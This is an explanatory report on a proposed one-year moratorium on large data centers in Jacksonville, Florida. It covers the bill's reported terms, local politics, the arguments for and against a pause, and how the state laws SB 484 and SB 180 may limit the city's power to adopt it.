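# The Proposed One-Year Data Center Moratorium in Jacksonville, Florida

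## What the bill would do and how Jacksonville would decide on it

In November 2026, Jacksonville city council members Jimmy Peluso and Moné Holder filed a bill that would place a one-year moratorium on large data center projects. During that year, the city could not accept, review or approve applications for data centers that use 15 megawatts of electricity or more. Existing data centers would be exempt. Peluso said the bill would go to the full council on Tuesday, November 24.

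These terms are known from a single November 20 news story, WOKV's *Jacksonville councilmen propose 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026), which the radio station took from the television newsroom Action News Jax. The reporter, Madison Foglio, gave the length of the pause, the threshold and the exemption, but not the bill's number or any of its wording. It is therefore still unclear how the bill defines a data center, what findings it includes, whether it requires a study, and whether a landowner could appeal or the council could end the pause early.

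Jacksonville, Illinois, is also working on a one-year data center moratorium, unrelated to the one proposed in Florida. WLDS's *Jacksonville Alderman discusses Data Center Moratorium Ordinance proposal* is about the Illinois city, where a committee was still revising drafts ahead of a December 14 council meeting.

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* defines one as a facility used mainly to store and process digital data. The main-use requirement matters because a hospital or a bank may run a large server room without being a data center in the ordinary sense.

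A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. It measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Utilities measure energy, the total electricity a site uses over a month or a year, in kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours. When a utility plans for a new customer, it looks first at the site's maximum draw, because it needs enough generators and wires to meet that demand even if the site reaches it only occasionally. Servers run day and night, so a data center's average draw tends to be closer to its maximum than an office's or a shop's.

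JEA, the city-owned utility, told Action News Jax that it supplies six small data centers, each using less than 5 MW. Jacksonville has no hyperscale (very large) data centers, which JEA says use 100 to 500 MW each. A developer in North Port, on Florida's Gulf coast, proposed a campus that falls between these sizes, with seven buildings, 896,000 square feet and an estimated draw of 50 MW. A city commissioner there said this was roughly enough to power every home in North Port, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* (2026).

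The right-hand column below shows the power figure multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, which is the most electricity a site could use if it ran at full draw all year.

| Site | Power (MW) | Most energy it could use in a year (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of JEA's six existing data centers | under 5 | under 43,800 |
| Threshold in the Jacksonville bill | 15 | 131,400 |
| Campus proposed in North Port | 50 | 438,000 |
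| Hyperscale data center, low end | 100 | 876,000 |
| Hyperscale data center, high end | 500 | 4,380,000 |

The threshold is three times the upper limit for any data center that JEA now serves and less than a sixth the size of the smallest hyperscale site. During the pause, a company could still apply to build a 10 MW facility, which would be at least twice the size of any data center in the city today. The bill would also cover many projects smaller than hyperscale. Its threshold is lower than the one in SB 484, Florida's 2026 data center law, which uses the term "large load customer" only for a site with an expected monthly peak of 50 MW or more.

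There is no agreed megawatt threshold for these moratoriums. When Orange County, which surrounds Orlando, adopted a one-year moratorium on December 1, its staff recommended 20 MW. Commissioner Kelly Martinez Semrad, who had proposed the pause, wanted 10 MW and argued that this was closer to practice elsewhere in the country. The commission kept 20 MW, according to Central Florida Public Media's *How an Orange County commissioner ended up voting against her own data* (2026). Jacksonville's sponsors chose 15 MW, but Foglio's story does not include their reasons.

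### What the reported terms leave open

All six existing data centers that JEA counts are far below the 15 MW threshold, so the moratorium would not cover them even without the exemption for existing sites. The exemption would make a difference only if an owner wanted to expand one past the threshold. It is not known whether the bill would allow that. If exempt sites may grow without limit, a developer could buy a small data center and enlarge it.

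The bill also doesn't specify how the city would measure the 15 MW. The city could use the electrical capacity the developer requests, the expected peak draw, or the draw of the first phase alone. Data center campuses are often built in phases, so if the city counted only the first phase, a developer could apply for 14 MW now and more later. Counting the whole planned campus would prevent this, but the city would have to rely on the developer's account of its plans.

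An exemption for "existing data centers" does not obviously cover a pending application. In North Port, the developer resubmitted its application online a few minutes into the meeting at which commissioners were to take up a moratorium. The city attorney warned that blocking a project already in the application process would invite a lawsuit that the city would struggle to win, and the commission advanced its moratorium with an exception for that proposal. No one has reported a pending application of 15 MW or more in Jacksonville. However, JEA has received at least 50 data center requests in recent years, according to WOKV, and it is unclear how many of those developers are still interested or have approached the city's planners.

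A data center developer in Jacksonville needs both the city's permission to build and electric service from JEA, so it matters what the word "application" covers. A pause on building applications would not necessarily stop JEA from studying or negotiating a request for power. Lakeland, a Florida city that also runs its own electric utility, addresses this more directly. Its moratorium, *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026), covers development permits, development orders and "other approvals" for both data centers and large load customers, so it is not limited to one type of building.

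The Lakeland draft also directs a review of the city's land development code, its comprehensive plan (the long-range document that guides growth) and other regulations. Peluso described a similar purpose for the Jacksonville bill, telling a reporter he wants it to get the planning department and JEA "on the same page". His statement does not bind anyone, however. If the bill names no study, responsible department or due date, the year could end with Jacksonville's rules unchanged.

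Some moratoriums can be waived. Orange County's lets the county commission waive the pause, a provision that Martinez Semrad called a "giant loophole" and tried to close. Reports on the Jacksonville bill don't indicate whether it has a similar provision. Even without one, a council can ordinarily repeal or amend its own ordinance, but that takes a new bill and new hearings, while a waiver might take a single vote.

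### The council, the mayor and JEA

Jacksonville and Duval County merged their governments in 1968, and the city council now does the work that a county commission does elsewhere in Florida. Jacksonville Beach, Neptune Beach, Atlantic Beach and the town of Baldwin kept their own governments. A city moratorium would therefore apply across most of the county, including its large rural areas. The Orange County pause is geographically narrower, covering only land outside that county's cities and towns.

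The council has 19 members, 14 from districts and five elected county-wide. Both sponsors are Democrats. Peluso represents District 7, which includes downtown, and won the seat in May 2023, according to his biography on the City of Jacksonville website. Holder won one of the county-wide seats, At-Large Group 1, in an August 2026 special election after Terrance Freeman, a Republican, gave it up to run for the Florida House. Republicans had held the seat for 11 years, and her victory narrowed their majority to 13–6, according to Jacksonville Today's *What a Democratic win on Jax City Council means for Duval County* (2026). Data centers had come up often in her campaign, and in September she told Action News Jax that she had heard about them "from the Beaches to Baldwin" (*Newly elected Jacksonville Councilmember to take on debate over Duval data center*, 2026).

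A bill needs ten votes to pass when all members are present. Even if every Democrat backed the moratorium, the sponsors would need four Republicans. But party may be a poor guide to the outcome. St. Johns County, which votes heavily Republican, imposed a pause of at least a year in early November (Hertz, 2026, *St. Johns County bans data centers for at least a year*). Clay and Nassau counties, which also lean Republican, had already acted.

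The conduct of JEA, the city-owned utility that provides electricity, water and sewer service, also matters here. JEA is an independent authority with its own chief executive and a board that sets its rates. The council influences it mainly through appointments, because the council president nominates some of the board's members. In February 2026, a subpoena came to light in which the State Attorney's Office sought texts and emails of Kevin Carrico, then the council president, about a JEA board appointment. Peluso asked Carrico to give up the presidency until prosecutors had finished, according to Jacksonville Today's *City Council president urged to step aside during JEA blowup* (2026). Nick Howland, a Republican, has since become council president.

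Like Florida's other larger electric utilities, JEA must file a ten-year site plan with the Florida Public Service Commission, and a city moratorium would not change that duty. The plan sets out expected demand and the power plants the utility intends to use to meet it. *Review of the 2026 Ten-Year Site Plans for Florida's Electric Utilities* (2026) contains JEA's answers to the commission staff's questions about its latest plan.

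### From filing to a vote

As of November 20, the bill had been filed and was awaiting introduction. No later coverage reports a committee referral, a hearing or a vote. The pause would begin only if the council passed the bill and it took effect.

When a bill is introduced, the council normally sends it without debate to one or more standing committees, which meet between council sessions. In spring 2026, for example, the council met on April 28 and May 12, and the agenda for the April 28 meeting listed five committees for the week of May 4 (Jacksonville City Council, 2026). Two of them have an obvious interest in data centers, the one that handles land use and zoning and the one that covers transportation, energy and utilities. The finance committee might also ask for the bill because of the tax revenue involved.

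If the bill changes the zoning code, the planning department and the city's advisory Planning Commission would review it before the land use committee made its recommendation. A bill that only told city staff to stop processing applications might require fewer steps, though a court could well treat it as a zoning measure anyway. The public could speak before the final vote. The council customarily holds hearings in the evening. When it moved its September 22 session forward by an hour, it still scheduled every item that required a public hearing for no earlier than 5 p.m. (Jacksonville City Council, *City Council Meeting*, 2026).

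Florida law also calls for cities to publish an estimate of what many kinds of proposed ordinance would cost businesses. Toms reported in *City releases proposed data center moratorium ordinance* that Lakeland prepared one for its moratorium and expected it to affect few businesses, partly because the city had no large load customers. Jacksonville could say much the same about existing companies, since none of JEA's current data centers comes near the threshold. The cost would fall on landowners and developers with plans for a new site, and it is much harder to estimate.

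An ordinary Jacksonville bill needs at least two council meetings after its introduction, one for the public hearing and one for the final vote. If the sponsors kept to their date of November 24, the earliest vote under the normal schedule would be in late December, and the holidays or a planning review could easily delay it until 2027. The bill would then go to Mayor Donna Deegan, a Democrat, who could sign it, let it become law without her signature or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the council, or 13 votes if all 19 members are present. Foglio's story reports no position from Deegan.

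By then the city would be close to an election. Council seats are on the ballot in spring 2027, and Holder's partial term ends on June 30, although she may run for a full one, according to News4JAX's *Vote 2026* (2026). Deegan is seeking a second term. Members who are running may find it easier to back a pause than to defend a particular project, or they may prefer to avoid the subject until the summer. A one-year moratorium that began in January 2027 would expire in January 2028, about six months into the next council's term, so the next council would have to set the permanent rules.

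## What supporters and opponents of a pause argue

"We're proposing this because I think it's what the constituency wants," Peluso said in the November 20 WOKV story. He also cited the 50 or more data center requests that JEA has received and the groundwater under the city, which he expects to attract developers. Holder has experience in land use planning, having joined the Jacksonville Planning Commission in 2023 and later chaired it, according to her City of Jacksonville biography. She is also a senior officer at the advocacy group Florida Rising.

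The November 20 story includes no comment from an opponent of the bill, the mayor, another council member, a business group or a union. But officials elsewhere in Florida debated the same kind of pause earlier in 2026, and much of what they said applies to Jacksonville, except for some points that don't fit because the city owns its electric utility.

### What the polls show

Peluso is probably right that many constituents dislike data centers, although the relevant polls are statewide and national. Stetson University surveyed 830 Florida adults online from September 14 to 21, 2026, and found that 54 percent opposed large data centers in their own communities and 27 percent supported them, according to Saunders in *Florida candidates clash over data centers as poll finds local opposition*. The university gave a margin of error of 4 percentage points, but that margin does not cover errors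 that come from who joins the survey panel, because the university did not draw respondents at random from the population. The 27-point gap is probably too large for such errors to eliminate.

Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of data centers in their area, according to Jacksonville Today's *St. Johns County is latest to consider moratorium on data centers* (June 2026). The article does not give the question's wording, the sample size or the survey dates. In the Stetson survey, 19 percent of respondents took neither side and two thirds of the rest were opposed, which is close to Gallup's figure.

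Neither poll is strong evidence of opinion in Duval County. The county has between 4 and 5 percent of Florida's population, so a proportional share of the Stetson sample would be fewer than 40 people. Both pollsters also asked about building data centers nearby, not whether a city should stop taking applications for a year. Someone who opposes a nearby data center might want a pause, a permanent ban or just a strict zoning code.

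It's also unclear how much data centers influence votes. Opposition often crosses ideological lines, as WOKV's *In a divided America, the left and right unite* (2026) reported from a Nebraska village. Commissioners in heavily Republican St. Johns County voted unanimously for a pause, according to WOKV's *St. Johns Commissioners place moratorium on data centers* (2026). In the 2026 race for governor, though, the Democratic nominee, David Jolly, promised a one-year statewide moratorium on his first day in office, while the Republican nominee, Byron Donalds, opposed one. Donalds led 51 to 39 percent among likely voters in the Stetson survey, but Saunders cautioned that this did not show how much data centers had influenced anyone's choice. A Republican on the Jacksonville council therefore has good reason to think that many constituents dislike data centers, but much less reason to think they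 would vote based on the issue.

### Acting before an application arrives

The main argument for a pause is that a city has the most freedom to write new rules when nobody has applied under the old ones. North Port acted after a developer had proposed a project, and had to exempt that project from its moratorium. Supporters can say that Jacksonville still has the chance to act before a developer applies.

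This argument assumes that the old rules are inadequate. Planners in other Florida counties have said that their own rules are. Central Florida Public Media reported that Marcos Bastian, a research chief in Orange County's planning division, told commissioners the county had no proper definition, land use category or regulations for data centers, which he called "a legitimately new thing". Axios' *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) quotes Mike Carabella as saying that the provisions of Pasco County's land development code "don't really regulate the use of data centers".

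If a zoning code has no category for data centers, planning staff have to fit a proposal into the nearest one, such as warehouse or light industry. If the zoning already allows that use on the site, the developer has a strong claim to approval, and staff may have no standards for generator noise or cooling equipment to apply. Peluso has not publicly identified such a gap in Jacksonville's code. His case would be stronger if he showed which category a 50 MW data center would fall into today and what the city could require of it.

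Steven Spina, the council president in Zephyrhills, near Tampa, wanted the council to have "all the facts" before it decided on land uses and property rights, so that it could defend itself against lawsuits, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Zephyrhills City Council votes unanimously for 1 year moratorium*. A one-year pause could give Jacksonville the same protection if the city uses it to study the issue.

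Supporters can also argue that the public tends to learn about data centers late. In Central Florida Public Media's *Data Centers Fuel AI Boom and Community Backlash* (2026), Tampa Bay Times energy reporter Emily Mahoney called their development "a very secretive process" in which even government officials often sign nondisclosure agreements. Florida legislators removed provisions from SB 484 that would have made local leaders tell the public about a planned data center, according to WUFT's *Alachua City Commission approves first reading of 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026).

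NextNRG, a Miami company, announced that it had secured a long-term lease on 1,600 acres in Nassau County, near Jacksonville International Airport, and that a hyperscale data center would occupy 400 of those acres. Alyson McCullough, who chairs the county commission, said the company had not been in contact with the county, according to Action News Jax's *Nassau residents raise alarm about possible plans for hyperscale data center*. But a NextNRG manager wrote to the county in April that the company had met county officials several times and had worked with JEA since 2022. That work included completed interconnection studies, which establish what a connection to the grid would require. The manager also described the data center as only a "future possibility", according to Jax Daily Record's *Nassau County pursuing 12-month moratorium on data center development*.

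Whichever account of the meetings is right, the episode suggests that a utility can do years of technical work with a company before the elected officials who control land use hear about a data center. This is a better argument for Peluso's wish to get JEA and the planning department "on the same page" than any he has given in public. It is less clear that a moratorium is the right remedy, because the council could ask JEA to report the size and location of large requests without stopping applications.

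### Neighboring counties

Ann Taylor, a St. Johns County commissioner, argued in June that her county needed a pause because if neighboring counties shut their doors, "we become the path of least resistance". Andy Dance, a Flagler County commissioner, made the same argument. He said all of Northeast Florida was getting inquiries and he did not want Flagler to be the "donut hole" in a ring of moratoriums, FlaglerLive reported.

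Both were describing their own counties, but by November their description fit Jacksonville better than it fit either county. Three of the four counties that border Duval have adopted pauses: Nassau, Clay and St. Johns.

The argument works only if developers treat neighboring counties as substitutes, and some may. A company that mainly wants cheap land near a fiber route could look across the county line, but it could also look in Georgia or wait a year. JEA also sells electricity in parts of Clay and St. Johns counties, so a developer who moved from one of those areas into Duval would have the same utility, with the same limits. Neither Taylor nor Dance pointed to a project that had moved because of a neighbor's pause. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since each new moratorium strengthens the case for the next one whether or not the first was a good idea.

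Martinez Semrad, the Orange County commissioner, also worried that Amendment 3, which Florida voters approved in November, would lead counties short of cash to seek quick revenue from data centers. The amendment raises the homestead exemption, the part of a main home's value that is free of property tax, to $125,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028, so local governments will collect less from homeowners. A supporter of the Jacksonville bill could conclude that the city should write its rules before its budget tightens, while an opponent could argue that the city should not turn away data centers that would pay taxes.

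### The 2024 climate warning

Concern about data centers in Jacksonville predates the bill by more than two years. In May 2024 John Burr, editor of the Jacksonville Climate Coalition's newsletter, reported that JEA had received "several inquiries" about supplying large data centers. In *Will electricity demand spike as data centers eye Northeast Florida?* (2024), Burr warned that utilities across the Southeast were planning natural gas plants to meet such demand, and that those plants would emit carbon dioxide for decades. He wanted solar or other clean sources to supply the added demand.

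Burr noted that JEA had decided to study a $1 billion gas plant before the inquiries came in. He also credited the utility for a 35-year agreement to buy power from three new solar facilities totaling 200 MW. With those, he wrote, JEA would produce about 17 percent of its power without fossil fuels; its goal is 35 percent clean energy by 2030.

Solar farms in Florida produce about a quarter of their rated output on average over a year, so by Burr's figures, all three facilities together would supply about half the energy that a single 100 MW data center could use. However, Burr did not propose a moratorium, and Peluso has not publicly given climate as a reason for one. A year's pause would reduce emissions only if it delayed a project, or if the rules that followed dealt with where the power comes from.

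### The case against a pause

The simplest objection is that Jacksonville has no project to pause. No one has reported a pending application for a hyperscale data center in the city, and JEA says it lacks the capacity to serve one. Christian Whitehurst, a St. Johns County commissioner, raised a similar doubt about his own county. He did not support Taylor's proposal in May, and in June he still doubted that developers would want to come. He said he could support a moratorium if it made people feel better, but he wanted the county's decisions to be "based in fact, not in fear". He stopped objecting well before the commission's unanimous vote in November, so he seems to have doubted that a pause was needed more than he worried it would do harm.

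This objection is weaker in Jacksonville than it first appears. JEA's statement covered only hyperscale sites, while the bill applies from 15 MW. JEA might well be able to supply a 20 MW or even a 50 MW data center. A larger developer might also bring its own power. NextNRG said any data center it built in Nassau County would have dedicated generation on site, according to Action News Jax's *Governor DeSantis signs data center bill into law*. Palm Coast council member Dave Sullivan thought the city should not shut out large companies willing to build their own power and utility plants.

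Other opponents say that a moratorium harms the economy. "Anytime you use moratorium, it kills economic development," said Charles Gambaro, a Palm Coast council member. Donalds argued that businesses would take a statewide pause as a sign that Florida was closed to investment, according to FOX 13's *AI data centers erupt as major battleground in Florida governor’s race*. In Texas, councilwoman Misty Spears opposed a pause in San Antonio because she thought the city could lose private investment and well-paid jobs, according to the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

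The argument that a pause would deter investment seems to conflict with the argument that no data center developer is coming. Opponents can reconcile the two by saying that a pause could deter other businesses. A manufacturer, for example, might worry that the city would suspend applications for its kind of project after it had bought land. That is possible, but Gambaro, Donalds and Spears offered no evidence that a one-year pause with a size threshold has had this effect anywhere. A company would also have trouble singling out Jacksonville, because so many Florida counties have now adopted pauses.

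The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told Central Florida Public Media that data centers supported more than 308,500 jobs in Florida in 2024 and contributed $3.5 billion in tax revenue. These are statewide totals for data centers of every size, and counts of jobs "supported" usually include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. Jay Stearman, a planner in Manatee County, south of Tampa, told commissioners that data centers generally offer few long-term jobs once they are running (Lane, 2026, *Manatee County passes moratorium on data centers*). These statements could both be true, because data centers need many more workers during construction than during operation. Jacksonville still needs an estimate of what it would lose if a particular project of 15 MW or more came a year late or went elsewhere, and neither statement provides one.

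San Antonio is a closer comparison because it also owns its electric utility, CPS Energy. In the City of San Antonio's *District 10 Councilmember Calls for Framework For Data Center* (2026), council member Whyte said data centers already bring CPS about $110 million a year in revenue. The city's gain is smaller because that figure doesn't subtract the cost of producing the power. Whyte wanted to recruit data centers while protecting the aquifer and other customers, which is as much an argument for rules as against a pause.

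Finally, opponents can argue that the state has already dealt with the biggest worry, higher electric bills. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 484 in May, he said residents should not pay "one more red cent for electricity" because of a hyperscale data center. But the law also left local governments in charge of land use, and a rule about electric rates doesn't address noise or where data centers are built. After the signing, McCullough said Nassau County still planned to vote on its moratorium, which it adopted the next month.

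### Permanent rules without a pause

Some critics of moratoriums want new rules but see no need to stop applications first. Kevin Doyle of the Consumer Energy Alliance, an advocacy group whose members include energy companies, urged Florida commissioners to develop clear standards "rather than a blanket moratorium". Doyle (2026) thought such standards would give residents confidence and developers "a reliable path to building". The Data Center Coalition takes the same position.

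Ty Miller, a Palm Coast council member, made the most concrete proposal, which was to sort data centers by how much power and water they use. Low-impact ones would be allowed "by right", meaning that a developer who met the written standards would get approval. High-impact ones would need a special exception, and the council would vote on each. Palm Coast already has a data center under construction that is expected to use up to 10 MW, and Miller's proposal could allow others like it. Gambaro opposed a moratorium but not this approach, so the two camps may be fairly close on the rules themselves.

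They still have to decide what happens to applications that arrive while the city is writing its rules. FlaglerLive concluded that Miller's and Dance's plans both amounted to moratoriums because both would prevent approvals during that time. If Jacksonville kept processing applications instead, developers who heard that stricter rules were coming would have a strong reason to file early. Doyle's approach is therefore safest if the city can write its rules quickly.

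An opponent of the bill could fairly ask why Jacksonville needs a full year to do work that others have partly done. In June, the Northeast Florida Regional Council voted unanimously to make data center growth an official regional issue, which gave its seven member counties and about two dozen cities access to planning, legal and economic help, according to FlaglerLive's *NE Florida Regional Council Declares Data Centers Regional Issue* (2026). Jacksonville could also draw on the work of neighbors that started earlier.

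### A ban on large sites

Some residents and officials think a pause is too weak. When Manatee County adopted its moratorium in October, Commissioner Jason Bearden asked how the county could write its plan to allow no data centers "from this day forward". He thought the county's water supply was too sensitive. The commission's chair, Tal Siddique, answered that there was not yet enough information to decide, according to WUSF's *Manatee County approves a 12-month moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). WUSF also lists Pinellas and Escambia counties as prohibiting such facilities outright. At the state level, Jolly said he would turn his one-year pause into a permanent ban if research found severe harm.

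The case for a ban is that a pause expires, and a later council with a tighter budget could then approve what the current one would have refused. A resident of Alachua, in north-central Florida, raised this worry when her city considered a pause, saying there was too little research on the environmental effects if a data center were allowed afterward. Further study would also leave some objections unresolved. Theresa Pontieri, a Palm Coast council member, was uncomfortable with data centers because of "mass data storage and surveillance", a concern that limits on noise or water use would not address.

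However, a ban would decide the matter before the city has studied it, and it probably carries more legal risk than a temporary stop. A ban on data centers of every size would also exclude facilities like the six that JEA already serves without reported trouble. Peluso and Holder could still lose support from members who want a ban, as well as from those who want no pause at all. In Alachua, the only commissioner to vote against the moratorium on first reading, Jackson Youmas, did so because he wanted "stronger language".

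### The factual questions behind the disagreement

People who object to data centers on principle, or to any moratorium on principle, will not change their minds over new figures. Most of the other arguments depend on questions that somebody could answer:

- How many of JEA's 50 or more requests are still active, and how many are for 15 MW or more? If the answer is none, Whitehurst's doubt applies to Jacksonville and the bill can wait. Several active requests would make it urgent.
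- Could JEA supply a data center between 15 and 100 MW, and could a larger one generate its own power? The claim that there is nothing to pause depends on both.
- What could the city refuse or require under its present code, and does Florida law let it stop applications while it writes a new one?
- Would SB 484 and JEA's rates keep the cost of a large data center off other customers' bills, and how much tax revenue and permanent work would one bring?
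- How much water would a data center of this size use in Jacksonville, and how much noise and exhaust would reach the people living near it?
- Have other places used their pauses to write better rules, and have any of them lost investment as a result?

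## Whether Florida law allows the city to pause applications

Florida courts have generally let cities pause applications while they write new zoning rules. In 2004, for example, an appeals court upheld a moratorium in Coral Springs. It is less clear whether Jacksonville still has that power. A 2025 state law, SB 180, stops cities from tightening their development rules until October 2027, and lawyers disagree about how far SB 484, the 2026 data center law, lets cities do so for large electricity users.

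### What a developer needs today

Jacksonville's zoning code lists the uses each district permits by right and those it allows only by exception. A developer whose project is on the permitted list needs site plan and building approvals but no vote. A developer seeking a use on the exception list applies to the Planning Commission. If the district doesn't allow the use at all, the developer must ask the council to rezone the land, often as a planned unit development, which is a custom district with its own conditions.

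It is unclear which route a data center of 15 MW or more would take. If planners fitted it into an existing industrial category, it might not need a vote. If they decided that no category fit, the developer would need a rezoning, which the council could refuse without a moratorium if it had evidence to support the refusal.

Tallahassee officials have argued over this point. Reese Goad, the city manager, said that under the city's plan and ordinances data centers "cannot exist in Tallahassee today". Commissioner Jeremy Matlow called that incorrect. He said the code doesn't define data centers, and that companies elsewhere put them on industrial land, which Tallahassee also has. The commission rejected a pause 3–2, according to WTXL's *Leon County moves to pause large-scale data centers*. Staff in Hillsborough County, which surrounds Tampa, take a view closer to Goad's. Data centers are not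 a permitted use in the county's standard districts, so a developer would need planned-development zoning, Williams reported in *Tampa moves toward possible data center moratorium*.

Business Observer's *Pinellas County closes the door on large-scale data centers* reports that county commissioners asked staff to prepare a resolution stating that the existing code does not allow large AI data centers. Such a resolution has a legal advantage over a moratorium because the county can argue that it is only interpreting its existing rules, not making them stricter. Jacksonville could try the same thing if its code does not allow data centers. But if the code already allows them in industrial districts, a developer could easily challenge the resolution.

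### What SB 484 preserves

The Senate passed SB 484 by 37–0 in February 2026, the House amended it and passed it 92–16 on March 11, and the Senate accepted the House's change by 31–6 two days later, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026). Governor DeSantis signed it on May 7. Most of the law deals with electricity rates and water permits and took effect on July 1, but the part on local land use, section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, took effect as soon as the bill became law.

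In the enrolled text of *Data Centers* (2026), the Florida Legislature found that facilities with heavy utility demands may present unusual planning problems, and stated its intent that local governments address these through their comprehensive plans and land development regulations. It also provided that local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development "granted by law with respect to large load customers".

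Many people have taken this as a broad grant of power. Flores (2026), in a column for Charlotte County, says the section gives local governments the authority to regulate data centers. DeSantis said the law left local governments "ultimately in control" of how their communities develop. *What Florida's New Data Center Law Means* (2026), by the Miami law firm Bilzin Sumberg, is a little more careful, saying that local governments keep their authority to plan for large projects, set conditions on them or deny them.

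The wording supports the law firm's description better than the county's. A city can "maintain" only authority it already has, and "granted by law" refers to other statutes for the extent of that authority. If SB 180 had already taken away Jacksonville's power to adopt stricter rules, the city may have had no such authority to maintain under SB 484. The section doesn't mention SB 180 or moratoriums.

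The state's threshold for a large load customer is also higher than the bill's, at 50 MW rather than 15 MW. The sentence in state law that preserves local authority covers only large load customers, so for a site between 15 and 50 MW, the city would have to rely on its ordinary zoning power, with whatever limits SB 180 puts on it. The city could point out that the legislature's finding refers to "data centers and other large load customers", which might suggest that lawmakers had data centers of every size in mind.

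The bill's sponsors could still use the state definition. It measures a site's peak as the highest average load over any 15 minutes, combines the load of all the companies that share a location, and includes the peak a customer expects to reach, not just current use. If the council adopted this method with a 15 MW threshold, that would settle much of the uncertainty about campuses built in phases.

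### What SB 180 prohibits

Florida lawmakers passed SB 180 after hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton struck the state in 2024. Its supporters presented it as a way to help people rebuild, but its restrictions on local government go well beyond damaged homes. Under section 28 of the act, in the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-190* (2025), a county that appears in the federal disaster declaration for any of the three storms, and any city within it, may not propose or adopt:

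- a moratorium on building or rebuilding on "any property damaged by such hurricanes";
- "more restrictive or burdensome amendments" to its comprehensive plan or land development regulations;
- "more restrictive or burdensome procedures" for reviewing, approving or issuing site plans, development permits and development orders.

The freeze covers Duval because all 67 Florida counties appear in at least one of the declarations, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Court ruling undercuts rural boundary. Orange County must decide whether to appeal* (2026). The freeze lasts until October 1, 2027, and applies retroactively to August 1, 2024. Any measure that violates it is void from the start.

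The ban on moratoriums covers only property that the hurricanes damaged, so it doesn't apply to a data center pause on undamaged land. The ban on more burdensome procedures is a much bigger problem for Jacksonville, because the bill would stop the city from accepting, reviewing or approving applications for a year, and few procedures could be more burdensome than that. State planning law also defines a development permit to include rezonings and special exceptions as well as building permits.

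SB 180 created a second restriction, section 252.422, that has no end date. It applies for a year after a hurricane makes landfall and covers any county that is listed in a federal disaster declaration and lies at least partly within 100 miles of the storm's track, along with the cities in that county. During that year, they may not adopt a moratorium on construction on "any property", damaged or not. A hurricane near Jacksonville could therefore block both a pause and any stricter permanent rules for another year, even after October 2027.

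Senator Nick DiCeglie, a Republican, tried to narrow the law in 2026. His bill, SB 840, would have ended the statewide freeze on June 30, 2026, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DiCeglie's bill to fix controversial SB 180 moves forward* (2026). The Senate passed it, but it died in a House subcommittee on March 13 (FastDemocracy, *Land Use Regulations for Local Governments Affected by Natural Disasters*). That day DiCeglie also withdrew an amendment that would have used another bill to cut the 100-mile distance to 50 miles (Florida Senate, *Senate Amendment*, 2026). At the start of December the freeze was still in force and due to end in October 2027.

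### How judges have applied SB 180

Two trial judges ruled against local governments under SB 180 in 2026. One of them, Circuit Judge Sandra Upchurch, decided in August that Palm Coast had violated the law by roughly doubling its impact fees, which are charges on new construction. She held that the higher fees were a land development regulation and more burdensome than the old ones, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). The city was considering an appeal.

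In November, Circuit Judge Tanya Davis Wilson voided an Orange County ordinance that required a majority plus one of the county commission to approve denser development in a designated rural area. Developers who wanted to build about 1,800 homes in the area had sued. Seventy-three percent of voters had approved putting the same requirement in the county charter, but the commission didn't add it to the comprehensive plan until May 2025. The county had not decided by December 1 whether to appeal, Central Florida Public Media reported.

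Neither case involved a data center or a moratorium, and a trial judge in Jacksonville wouldn't have to follow either decision. Both still hurt the bill's chances in court. Orange County's ordinance only raised the number of votes a project needed. If that is too burdensome, a judge would probably say the same of a rule that keeps a project from getting a vote at all.

Developers have also used SB 180 against a moratorium in Deltona, a city between Orlando and Daytona Beach. Deltona approved a nine-month pause on residential development on June 30, 2025, four days after DeSantis signed the law, and developers gave notice that they intended to sue, according to 1000 Friends of Florida's *Local Impacts of SB 180*. The group, which campaigns on growth planning, also says state officials rejected a local policy that applied only to new development and not to rebuilding. Jacksonville could therefore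 find it hard to argue that SB 180's restrictions apply only to storm recovery.

A court might strike down SB 180, which at least 25 cities and counties have challenged. In December 2025 a Leon County judge declined to block the law while the case continued, as WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025) reported. In March 2026 Judge Angela Dempsey dismissed four of the five counts in the main complaint, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026). She let an Orange County resident, Rachel Hildebrand, continue to argue that the law is arbitrary and too vague, and she allowed a claim that the state had imposed costs on local governments without paying for them to proceed. Jacksonville can't count on a ruling in that case before the council votes.

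### How other governments have dealt with the conflict

The Hillsborough County attorney's office took the strictest view, advising that SB 180 would not allow the five-year moratorium on AI data centers that Commissioner Donna Cameron Cepeda originally wanted. In August the commission instead told staff to draft a ban that would be ready when the freeze ends in October 2027. Alspach (2026) noted in *Hillsborough County to draft large-scale data center ban* that other counties under the same restriction had passed moratoriums anyway.

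Hillsborough County may have since changed its position. On November 10, its commissioners deferred a proposal to schedule hearings on a one-year moratorium. Tampa's city council, in the same county, has asked its lawyers for an "interim development control or moratorium ordinance" and voted to send it to public hearings, Williams reported. The county's and city's lawyers have therefore at times acted on quite different readings of the same law.

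Pinellas County asked its lawyers the right question, whether SB 484 overrides parts of SB 180, and was waiting for their opinions in May, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*. Nassau County invited a lawyer from Nabors, Giblin & Nickerson, a firm that specializes in local government, to explain how the two laws fit together. Tyler Nolen of the Northeast Florida Regional Council sent the recording to Putnam County in July because he thought it might help officials there (Nolen, 2026, *Data Center Discussion SB-484 & SB-180*). It could also help Jacksonville's council.

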